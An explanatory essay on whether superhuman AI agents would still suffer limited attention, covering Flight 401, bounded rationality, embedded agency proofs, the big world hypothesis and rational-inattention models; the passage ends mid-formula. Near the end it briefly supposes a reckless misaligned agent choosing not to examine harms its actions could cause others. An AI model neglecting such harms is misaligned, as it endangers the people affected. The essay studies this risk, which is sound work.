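# Limited attention in superhuman AI agents

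## The question and the terms it needs

An agent has limited attention when it has more to keep track of than it can process. People constantly face this limit, and it causes accidents even among experts. AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might do harm and how people can prevent it. One open question in the field is whether an AI with far more computing power than a human brain would still have limited attention. The question mostly concerns AI agents, which are programs that take actions to achieve a goal, such as running a computer network or trading in a market, instead of only answering questions.

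The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami on 29 December 1972 shows how a trained crew can fail through a lapse of attention. As the aircraft came in to land, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked in place did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and began looking for the fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes what happened next. The captain and first officer spent about two minutes discussing the light's jammed lens. During that time a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its set altitude, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. About a minute later an air traffic controller noticed an altitude reading of 900 feet on the radar display. Brief errors in such readings were common, and the controller asked only how things were coming along.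 The first officer noticed a problem with the altitude seven seconds before the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

NTSB investigators found that the captain had not made sure that one of the pilots watched the flight at all times, although there were enough people in the cockpit to do so and reading an altimeter takes only a glance. Experts have similar lapses in calmer settings. In one experiment, most of the radiologists who searched scans for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in them.

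A machine with vastly more processing power seems unlikely to fail in this way. It could work on the light and still read the altimeter a thousand times a second. But the cockpit may make the problem look easier than it is, because engineers had already decided which quantities a crew needs to watch and had fitted instruments and alarms for them. An AI agent working in the wider world has no such instruments. It has to find out what deserves watching, and that may be more than any amount of computing can cover.

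### The basic terms

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts in, so it is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, explains the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of what she is trying to influence. Among other difficulties, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Every real AI system is in Emmy's position. It runs on chips in a building, and the building, the power supply and the people who maintain them are all part of the world the system would have to understand.

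*Attention* here means the share of its limited processing that an agent gives to a particular matter. It does not refer to the calculation that engineers call attention in transformer networks, the design behind most language models. The economic view of attention goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes his 1971 remark that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention", so somebody has to decide which sources get attention.

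*Capacity* is how much information an agent can take in, store and process in a given time. The time limit matters as much as the size of the memory. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on the design of agents, describes an agent that must decide what to do within a tenth of a second, and so has to trade thinking against acting. Processing matters too, because an agent can have a fact without having worked out what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The person already knows enough, in principle, to calculate the digit, but the calculation might cost more than the prize.

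*Tracking load* is how much information an agent would have to process to keep up with everything relevant to its goals. It depends on the agent, its goals and its surroundings. A thermostat has almost no capacity, but it keeps up because its load is a single temperature. A head of government has too much to keep up with, even with a human brain and a staff of thousands.

*Bounded rationality* is Herbert Simon's term for choosing as well as one can with limited information, time and computation. In 1955, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed that economists give up their ideal decision-maker, who knows the options and can calculate which is best, and study agents with the information and computing power that real organisms have. Such agents search for options and accept one that is good enough, which Simon later named "satisficing". The term "bounded rationality" probably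 first appeared in print in 1957, when Simon wrote that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it would have to solve to be fully rational (quoted in Barros, *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*).

In the 1957 passage, Simon compares the capacity of the human mind with the size of the problems it faces. Whether his conclusion also holds for a machine depends on the machine's capacity and the size of its problems. Simon thought computers were limited too. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), refers to the "limited computational powers of men and computers" and describes rationality as bounded whenever "it falls short of omniscience". On that definition any superhuman AI would be boundedly rational, since nobody expects one to know everything, so the label alone does not distinguish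 a system that overlooks trivia from one that overlooks a falling aircraft. Barros similarly complains that the concept owes some of its popularity to being so unspecific.

### More attention and enough attention

People often confuse the question of whether an advanced AI would have more attention than a person with the question of whether it would have enough for what it must track. It would have more, because computers already take in text and sensor readings far faster than people can, and an operator with enough hardware can run many copies of a program at once. But comparing the AI with people cannot show whether it would have enough.

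Suppose a human manager can follow 10 of the 100 matters that bear on a job. An AI that replaces the manager can follow 10,000, but because it works faster, in more places and against automated rivals, a million matters now bear on what it does. The AI has a thousand times the manager's attention but covers only 1% of its load, compared with the manager's 10%. If the load had stayed at 100, the AI could have covered all of it with 1% of its attention.

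Let C stand for capacity and L for tracking load. An agent has enough attention when C is at least as large as L. Raising C achieves this if L stays constant or grows more slowly. If L grows at least as fast as C, an agent that starts with too little attention will have too little at every size.

The same confusion came up in a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the limits of prediction, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which questions the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability. One reader replied that the title and the opening make separate claims, and that both can be true of the same machine. The reader imagined an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together, each running at 100 times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would still be far beyond any human institution.

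### What might keep the load high

Writers who doubt that computing power would be enough usually point to some mix of other fast AI systems, chaotic processes and vast numbers of possible states.

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, and each uses a program that resets its price whenever the other's price changes. To set a good price, each program has to predict what the other will do while the other is trying to predict it. A faster computer helps one shop until the other buys one too. Simon called this kind of mutual prediction "outguessing" and counted it among the situations that the classical theory of rational choice handled badly.

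Weather is the usual example of *chaos*, in which tiny differences in the starting state quickly grow into large ones. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Extra computing power cannot remove the source of the error, because no instrument measures the starting state perfectly. An equally important point, raised by a reader in a comment on the essay, is that people cope with weather both by predicting it and by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Similarly, an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to control. An agent that can arrange its surroundings in this way needs to track less.

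Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon then tried a selective method on two such positions, which was to look for a line leading to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the line if any reply spoiled it. This required examining fewer than 100 continuations. A limited agent can therefore cope with an enormous number of states if it can tell which ones to ignore. The rules of chess make this much easier because they define winning, and nothing off the board can affect the result. An agent acting in the world has to judge for itself what is relevant, and it can judge wrongly.

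### Why the answer matters, and the two sides

The practical concern is accidental catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended. A system can do its task well, with no part broken, and still cause something its designers were trying to avoid, for instance because the instructions left out a consequence that became important only once the system acted.

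If an AI system can be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to notice the danger, safety work needs to cover accidents as well as AI systems that pursue harmful goals and people who misuse AI. Such accidents would be unlikely if any system that powerful could also track every relevant danger and gave those dangers their proper weight. Safety work could then concentrate on harmful goals and misuse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict in *The Hot Mess of AI* that AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

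The hopeful answer is that agents will make fewer mistakes of inattention as they become more capable, because an agent only needs to track what could go badly wrong. That may be a short list even in a very large world, and a capable agent could shorten it by slowing down, keeping safety margins and staying out of situations it cannot predict. It might also model much of the world from few measurements, since a simulation built from millions of identical parts needs only one set for all of them.

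The doubtful answer is that the load on an agent's attention grows as the agent becomes more capable. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that runs inside its environment and therefore always has less capacity than the whole, whereas in the usual machine learning set-up an agent can in principle grow larger than its environment. Rival systems also improve as the agent does. A more powerful agent does more, so more of what happens around it is a side effect of its own actions. Even if the list of serious dangers is short, the agent has to use some of its attention to work out what belongs on it.

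Neither answer follows from the definitions. A thermostat is much smaller than its world and has all the attention it needs, but an agent more capable than any human can still have too little. The answer depends on how fast the load grows as agents become more capable, and on whether anything an agent doesn't track could do great harm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can establish that a limit holds for an agent of any size, which no experiment can do. They rely on idealised descriptions of the agent and its world. Lewandowski and colleagues, for example, treat the agent as a simple automaton inside an environment with infinitely many possible states. A result of this kind is certain for the automaton, but it does not establish how much a real system would miss or whether that would matter.

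Experiments measure actual systems and can change one condition at a time. Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers from each model to most of their questions and calculated how much of its error came from inconsistency rather than a consistent tendency towards the same wrong answer. That share rose as the models reasoned for longer. In larger models, it fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. The study used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Experiments in this field date quickly, and a trend across a few model sizes is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any of those tested.

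Records of deployed systems come from settings where money or lives were at stake and that nobody had simplified for a test. Their weakness is that each event happens only once. For Flight 401, NTSB investigators had a cockpit voice recording and a printout of 62 recorded quantities, far more than is available for most accidents. They also had a post-mortem finding that a tumour had thinned part of the captain's brain. They could debate whether the tumour had played any part, but they could not repeat the approach with a healthy captain, or with one pilot told to watch the instruments.

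## Proofs about agents inside the world they model

Theories of rational choice often assume an agent that is larger than its environment. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, says such an agent can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every course of action, and keep every possible version of the environment in mind until the evidence settles which one is real. A phone can do all this for noughts and crosses, because nine squares allow at most 19,683 arrangements of marks.

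An embedded agent can't record the full state of its world, first because it has fewer possible states than the world does. Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, and 10 of them make up the agent. The agent has 2¹⁰ possible settings, or 1,024, while the world has 2¹⁰⁰, so each of the agent's settings has to stand for 2⁹⁰ states of the world on average. A larger agent could distinguish more states, but as long as part of the world lies outside the agent, some states will share a record.

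### The realizability problem

The standard theory of learning from evidence is Bayesian reasoning. The agent starts with a collection of hypotheses and gives each a probability. Every observation moves probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it. Many of the theory's guarantees depend on *realizability*, which means that the exactly true hypothesis is in the collection and starts with a probability above zero. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot hold even one complete and accurate description of its world, so the true hypothesis is missing from its collection and those guarantees no longer apply.

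Even when all of an agent's hypotheses are wrong, it is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best of them. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, its total prediction error, measured in bits, will never exceed that hypothesis's own error by more than about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), however long it runs. But *Embedded Agency* lists several things that can still go wrong, including badly calibrated probabilities, mistakes about causes, and beliefs that never settle.

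An agent's beliefs can fail to settle, however much data it sees, if none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over a long run of tosses, the agent will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and it will keep switching forever.

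Some theorists have tried to repair the theory using AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. No program can compute AIXI, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct repair, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its environment. They proved that for some sequences of actions this agent fails to learn a very simple world, in which each reward equals the action just taken. More computing power would not fix this fault, because the agent already has an unlimited amount. The fault may not be serious, because the agent might never choose those sequences, and a small correction that makes its probabilities add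 up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment.

A more thorough repair uses *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can include the true world, which contains them, among their hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds a variant of the method that also restores realizability. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are an excellent approach with one serious limitation, that the agents still need unlimited computing power. So theorists can largely solve the puzzle of an agent reasoning about a world that contains it, but not yet for agents with limited computing power.

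Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent could, in one sense, hold the right model of the world. Laws can be short even when the world they govern is enormous, so the agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows. Such an agent lacks processing power rather than storage, much like Savage's gambler with the digit of π. Faster hardware would therefore help, because it lets an agent work out more consequences in the time it has.

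### Modelling oneself

An embedded agent has to model a world that includes the agent. In *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of this part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey, Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose an agent has 1,000 pages of memory and uses 100 of them for a model of the world. A model with every detail would have to describe all 1,000 pages, including the 100 that hold the model, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of itself, and so on.

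The regress applies only to complete, up-to-date detail. A program can contain a copy of its own source code, using a technique called quining, because the code is a fixed text. But it can't hold a full record of what every part of its memory contains at each moment and still have room for anything else.

Self-modelling is an unusually clear example of a demand that grows as fast as an agent's capacity, because doubling the agent's memory doubles what a complete self-model must describe. But agents rarely need a complete self-model. A driver needs to know how fast they react and whether they are tired, but not the state of each of their neurons. An incomplete self-model would matter for safety if an important fact about the agent's behaviour could be found only in the detail it left out.

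### The big world hypothesis

Everything so far concerns the state of the world, and an agent can often act well without knowing that. The big world hypothesis is a stronger claim, about action. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards), and his former student Khurram Javed set it out in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) had already summarised it in an announcement of a talk by Javed, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023). According to this summary, in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, even with infinite data.

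This is an empirical claim, and Sutton argues that growth in computing power need not make it false. His main reason, given in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by a venture capital firm, is that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. Those agents, like the rival shop's pricing program, will probably gain from better hardware too. Sutton also points to physical detail, such as friction and wear in a robot's motors, which no simulator fully captures. Javed adds that there will always be more to learn. They conclude that an agent should never stop learning, because it has the resources only for an approximation suited to the part of the world it is in, and must revise that approximation when it moves on. The two have a stake in this conclusion, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents.

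The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, which a large agent can represent using only part of its capacity. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ particles, yet an astronomer can predict eclipses from the positions and motions of three bodies. Rivals with bigger computers don't make eclipses harder to predict, so Sutton's main reason doesn't apply in this case.

Sutton and Javed's interviewer pointed out that several driverless car companies train their systems mostly in simulation, which suggests that a fairly small artificial world can contain what a driver needs. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep finding and correcting the places where the simulator differed from the road. Sutton added that a car on a real road will still meet something unexpected. Javed's reply is a good argument that finding out what matters takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show that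 what they find is too large for the agent. In this case, the finished program fits in a car. Both views are only about "many" problems, so both can be right, and an agent that works in a wide range of settings will probably meet problems of each kind.

### An agent in the Game of Life

Lewandowski and colleagues aimed to state the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier researchers had usually imposed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski's group wanted the limit to follow from the fact that the agent is inside its world.

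Lewandowski and colleagues give John Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable world. It has an infinite grid of black and white squares, which all update together in steps. A black square stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white square turns black if exactly three are. The same rule applies everywhere and uses only adjacent squares, a property they call uniform locality. The grid is also computationally universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation. They call a world with both properties a *universal-local environment*.

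Because the rule is local, an observer can predict the colour of one square a single step ahead from the current colours of 9 squares, the square itself and its neighbours. Predicting two steps ahead requires 25 squares, and predicting k steps ahead requires (2k + 1)², or 40,401 squares for 100 steps. The area that could affect the result keeps growing, even though the rule stays the same.

Because the grid can carry out any computation, a patch of it can be an agent. Some squares serve as inputs, others as outputs, and the rest hold the agent's internal state. One function updates the internal state from the inputs, and another sets the outputs. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, and it sees only what reaches its input squares.

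A short proof shows that the agent's capacity is limited. An agent with 20 internal squares has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, internal states. Without fresh input, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and start repeating itself, so there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce. Adding squares raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further limitations. The agent takes up space, so it can't read the finest details of its world, and each of its steps may take several steps of the grid, so the world changes while it computes.

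None of this yet shows that an agent would *want* more capacity. For that they define a goal, *interactivity*, using K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest such program when it receives another sequence y to work from. Then:

Interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a very short program can produce its future behaviour. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the description of its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that follows from what came before.

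Their first theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the highest achievable interactivity, both of which rise with the agent's capacity. The upper bound is the capacity plus a constant, since the agent's behaviour can't take much longer to describe than the agent itself. The lower bound is a fixed fraction of the capacity minus a constant. An agent with this goal can therefore use more capacity, however much it has.

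The second theorem concerns learning. No general method can calculate K, so Lewandowski's group uses prediction error instead. The agent learns to predict its own future behaviour. To score it, they run two copies of its predictor over the next few steps, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's. They prove that an agent seeking to maximise this score is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), which Lewandowski co-wrote, had proposed these two properties as the requirements for an artificial test of life in a big world.

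They also tried the goal on real neural networks. The agent produced a list of 1,000 numbers at each step, looked 10 steps ahead, and adjusted itself to raise its score. One version chose its actions with a deep linear network, in which each layer outputs weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The other used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and let a network represent far more complicated functions. The linear network kept its score up, and its actions resembled a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot.

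### What the theorem shows about ordinary goals

The result is less general than it sounds. The environment is infinite by construction, which guarantees that no agent can catch up with it. This is probably the least troubling assumption, because the switch example makes the same point in a finite world. But even in an infinite world, an agent may not need to pay constant attention. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of black squares with nothing near it never changes. Influences travel at most one square per step, so an agent whose only goal was to protect the block could stop watching for a while whenever the surrounding area was empty.

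The results depend much more on the choice of goal. The score in the second theorem counts only the benefit of continuing to learn, so an agent that freezes its predictor scores exactly zero by definition. A thermostat would also score almost zero, although it succeeds in keeping a room warm. Under the original definition, even a machine that repeats the same 1,000 random digits in a loop scores well, because the digits are hard to describe from scratch but easy to copy from the past. In the part of the proof that deals with automata, an agent "stops learning" only if its internal state stops changing altogether, so a ticking clock would count as still learning.

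Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can learn any behaviour with equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that serves ordinary goals. Even if that is correct, it would mean that high interactivity is enough for such goals, not that the goals require it. Wyeth and Hutter write that an older model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a set of bits in the environment's memory, covers every problem of embeddedness. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

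The experiment is even less relevant to attention, because the agent observed only its own actions and had no outside world to keep up with. A stack of linear layers can't represent anything that a single layer can't, so depth helped by letting the network change faster, not by letting it represent more. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski's group notes that instability in their training method may partly explain why the ReLU version failed.

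### A machine that defies predictions

A different argument starts from a predictor with unlimited capacity. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if this intellect encountered a box with a red light and a green light. The box is simple to build and needs only a few lines of code. It takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and then flashes the other one.

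If an intellect has to tell the box its prediction, the prediction will be wrong every time, even if the world is completely deterministic. More computing power doesn't help, because the prediction is one of the causes of the event. The intellect would first have to predict its own prediction, then revise that in light of the result, and so on without end. MIRI gives a similar example of a mapmaker trying to draw the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else.

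The device shows that no system can be part of the world, predict everything in it correctly, and reveal its predictions to anyone who asks. A predictor that keeps its forecast to itself can still be right about the box every time, and so can a bystander who hears what someone else tells the box. Ismael also points out that for many subjects, such as the tides in New Zealand, predictions affect the outcome too little to matter. The effect matters a great deal in elections and stock markets, where people change what they do when they learn what others expect. A powerful AI agent would probably have more trouble with this than a weak one, because more people and programs would be watching what it did and working out what it expected.

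But the box is not an example of limited attention, because the predictor hasn't overlooked anything. It knows exactly how the box works, and it can safely bet that its own announcement will turn out false. It can even control the light by announcing the colour it doesn't want. Ismael generalises this by treating a decision as a kind of prediction that makes itself true, so an agent doesn't need to forecast what it can settle by choosing.

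Ismael's second argument is more directly about what an embedded agent can track. To calculate the future from the laws of physics, a predictor needs the total state of the world at some moment, which no part of the world can collect. In Newton's physics, a list of facts, however long, never includes the fact that nothing else exists, so something not on the list might arrive and change the result. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so a predictor can never observe in advance everything that will affect a future event. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so if a flare left the Sun five minutes ago, nobody here can know about it until its radiation arrives in three minutes. This resembles the widening square of cells in the Game of Life, except that here the missing information is out of reach however much the agent can process.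 Like the other limits, this one applies only to complete prediction, and engineers routinely protect satellites against flares they can't foresee.

### Whether a compressed model is enough

The main objection to all these arguments is that an agent needs only a compressed model that keeps what matters. *Embedded Agency* supports this up to a point. Demski and Garrabrant expect embedded agents to rely on high-level models of things like tables and chairs instead of atoms, and they suggest that everything people value exists only at that level. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* similarly criticizes benchmarks that test whether an agent remembers everything in its past, because doing well in the world is unlikely to require it.

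Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, gave the objection mathematical support. They designed a simple learning agent that compresses its history into a small summary and uses that to choose its actions. They proved that the time it needs to approach its long-run level of performance depends on the complexity of the summary and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the summary allows, but not on the complexity of the environment. The long-run performance the agent loses by being simple is at most a constant multiple of what they call distortion, which measures how far the summary misjudges the value of actions by grouping different histories together.

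Their example is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per time step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing in each step. Slow service also hurts the station's reputation, so the number of new customers depends on the longest of the last dozen service times. The agent's summary is a single bit recording whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents in the same position never gave up slow service. Over 200 simulated runs, Dong's agent discovered that its choices affected how many customers came, and it earned more, although its summary contained nothing about reputation.

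Two conditions of the theorem matter a great deal for safety. First, the designer supplies the rule for making the summary, and the guarantee depends on how good that rule is. If the summary treats a safe situation and a dangerous one as the same, the distortion may be large, and so may the loss. Second, the theorem defines success as average reward over a long period, and compares the agent with policies whose average recovers to the same level whatever has happened before. An irreversible disaster breaks that condition. The proof therefore provides little assurance about the accidents that worry people most, though it does show that a complicated world is not in itself an obstacle to acting well.

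The objection also confuses two meanings of "small". A model can take up very little memory and still need constant attention to stay accurate. In the world of 100 switches, suppose the agent cares only about whether a certain lamp is on. It can't see the lamp, but it can check the 90 switches outside itself. If the lamp depends on only three of them, the agent can ignore the other 87. Now suppose that flipping any of the 90 changes whether the lamp is on. One bit is still enough to record the lamp's state, but the agent has to notice every flip. If it misses one, its record will be wrong until it makes another mistake.

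The two versions of this world are the same size, and the agent has the same capacity in both, so the counting argument and the proof that a finite agent can't represent everything around it apply to both. These proofs show that the agent must leave something out, but not that it will leave out anything important. Whether it does depends on how the lamp is wired and how well the agent chooses what to watch.

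## The theory of dividing limited attention

The economic theory of *rational inattention* describes how an agent with limited attention can best choose what to ignore. The agent ignores information when the effort of processing it would outweigh its value to the agent. The theory assumes that the agent chooses ideally, so no agent with the same capacity and goals can expect to lose less through inattention.

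### Attention as a channel

Christopher Sims, an American economist, developed the theory to explain why people react slowly even to free information, such as the prices in a newspaper. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's observations can influence their actions only through a communication channel with finite capacity. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised the measure of capacity, which engineers use to state the speed of internet connections. Its unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty that one toss of a fair coin resolves.

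The attention an agent pays is the amount of uncertainty it removes on the way to acting:

Attention = H(world) − H(world | action)

H is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and H(world | action) is the uncertainty about the world that remains for someone who sees only what the agent did. If a shopkeeper charges the same price whatever happens to costs, an observer can't learn anything about costs from the price, so the shopkeeper's attention to them is zero. Information that the agent sees or hears counts only if it affects behaviour. By this measure, the altitude chime on Flight 401 got no attention even if the crew heard it, because nobody acted on it.

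*Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* (Sims, 2006) treats a person's capacity as a single stock to share among everything the person is uncertain about. The person also chooses what kind of mistakes to risk. *Rational Inattention: A Review* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. An employer who divides attention well will rarely reject an excellent applicant or hire a terrible one, and will make most mistakes about borderline applicants, where a mistake does little harm. Similarly, a person who pays a fee whenever their bank balance is negative will follow low balances more closely than high ones.

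This supports the hopeful answer about large agents, because an agent that divides its attention well makes mostly minor mistakes. But the theory also predicts that such an agent will sometimes decide without looking at the evidence at all. For example, an employer who is confident enough about applicants from a certain group will accept or reject them without reading their applications.

### A worked example

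Suppose an agent has to estimate the temperatures of a building's boiler room, office and cellar. The temperatures vary independently and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), with variances of 16, 4 and 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the boiler room is typically about 4 degrees from its average, the office 2 and the cellar 1. The agent's loss is the sum of its squared errors, so all three rooms matter equally. Before the agent attends to any room, its best guess for each is that room's average temperature, so its expected squared errors equal the variances.

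One bit of attention to a Gaussian quantity can at best halve the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. Using the bit on the boiler room cuts its squared error from 16 to 4, a reduction of 12. Using it on the office would reduce the squared error there by 3, and using it on the cellar would reduce it by 0.75. An agent with only one bit therefore uses it on the boiler room.

| Capacity | Bits for boiler room, office, cellar | Squared error left in each |
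|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0, 0, 0 | 16, 4, 1 |
| 1 bit | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 1 |
| 3 bits | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 6 bits | 3, 2, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼ |

The agent can also spend fractions of a bit. A little extra attention reduces an error in proportion to its current size, so it helps most where the error is largest. After the first bit, the boiler room and the office both have an error of 4, and the agent divides the next two bits equally between them. The cellar gets none of these first 3 bits because its error is only 1. Beyond 3 bits, all three errors are equal, and the agent divides any further capacity equally among the three rooms.

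Engineers use the same rule to compress data, and call it *reverse water-filling*. Three columns, 16, 4 and 1 units tall, stand in a tank where the water level starts at 16 and falls as capacity rises. The submerged part of each column is the remaining error. The cellar's column, the shortest, stays submerged until the water falls below 1. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) explains that when few bits are available, the best code sends no information about some of the least variable parts of a signal. In the extreme case, according to *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024), only the most variable part gets any bits.

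Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, gives a method for finding the water level with any number of quantities. The first step is to assume that the agent watches everything and calculate the equal error its capacity would allow. For the building with one bit, this is the cube root of 16 × 4 × 1 × 2⁻², or about 2.5. But the agent's error about the cellar was only 1 to begin with, and attention can't increase that error. The next step is therefore to drop the cellar and repeat the calculation for the other two rooms, which gives the square root of 16 × 4 × 2⁻², or 4. The office's error is already 4, so it needs no attention either, and the boiler room gets the whole bit.

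### What the agent does not value

So far, a degree of error has mattered equally in every room. When it doesn't, Fulton's solution multiplies each variance by the importance of the quantity and uses the result in place of the variance in the water-filling rule. If errors about the cellar matter only a hundredth as much, its column is 0.01 units tall instead of 1. The agent will ignore the cellar until the water has fallen to 0.01, which takes about 5.3 bits for the boiler room and 4.3 for the office, or 9.6 in total. By then the agent knows the boiler room's temperature to within about a tenth of a degree, but its typical error about the cellar is still one degree.

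The agent divides its attention according to what it values, even when other people value different things. By its own standards it has made no mistake, because its error about the cellar adds only 0.01 to its loss. But suppose a neighbour keeps vaccines in the cellar and cares about all three rooms equally. At 9.6 bits, the cellar accounts for about 98% of the squared error that the neighbour cares about.

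In this building, each time the cellar's importance falls by another factor of 100, the agent needs about 6.6 more bits of capacity before it starts to watch the cellar. At a millionth of the importance, it starts when its capacity reaches about 23 bits. An agent with much more capacity would therefore watch the cellar even if it cared about it only slightly. If the cellar had no importance, the agent would never watch it, and any extra capacity would go to measuring the other two temperatures more exactly. This would change if the cellar's temperature helped to predict something the agent valued, but the temperatures in this example are independent.

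An agent can also neglect a harm because somebody else would bear most of it. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Information Processing and Limited Liability*, model an agent whose losses are capped, such as an executive who can lose a job and a bonus but not the billions the firm might lose. They prove that such an agent processes less information than one who would bear the whole loss, as long as the latter would process any. The gap is largest for very bad and very unlikely events. If a mistake would cost the firm $10 million but the executive only $1 million, information that prevents it is worth a tenth as much to the executive as to the firm.

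*Rational overoptimism and limited liability* (2024) applies a similar argument to banks. In its model, inattentive banks underestimate the chance that borrowers will default, and they lose money after credit booms. Capped losses are one reason rational lenders might choose not to examine the risks. A reckless misaligned agent, which gives too little weight to harms its actions may cause, would have the same reason not to examine those harms.

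Even an agent that bears all its losses will prepare badly for rare events. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events*, by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, models agents that use limited attention to decide in advance how to act in different circumstances. They prepare until the expected loss from acting badly in each set of circumstances, multiplied by the probability of those circumstances, is the same. If normal times have a probability of 99.9% and a crisis 0.1%, the expected loss in the crisis is 999 times as large. This is the water-filling rule again, with probability in place of importance. Extra capacity lowers both losses, so an agent with more capacity would do better in a crisis than one with less facing the same circumstances. But it would know in advance that it would still do far worse in a crisis than in normal times.

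### Why the ratio matters

Now let an agent follow n independent quantities that matter equally and all have variance σ². An agent with capacity C gives each of them C/n bits, and the squared error left in each is:

σ² × 2^(−2C/n)

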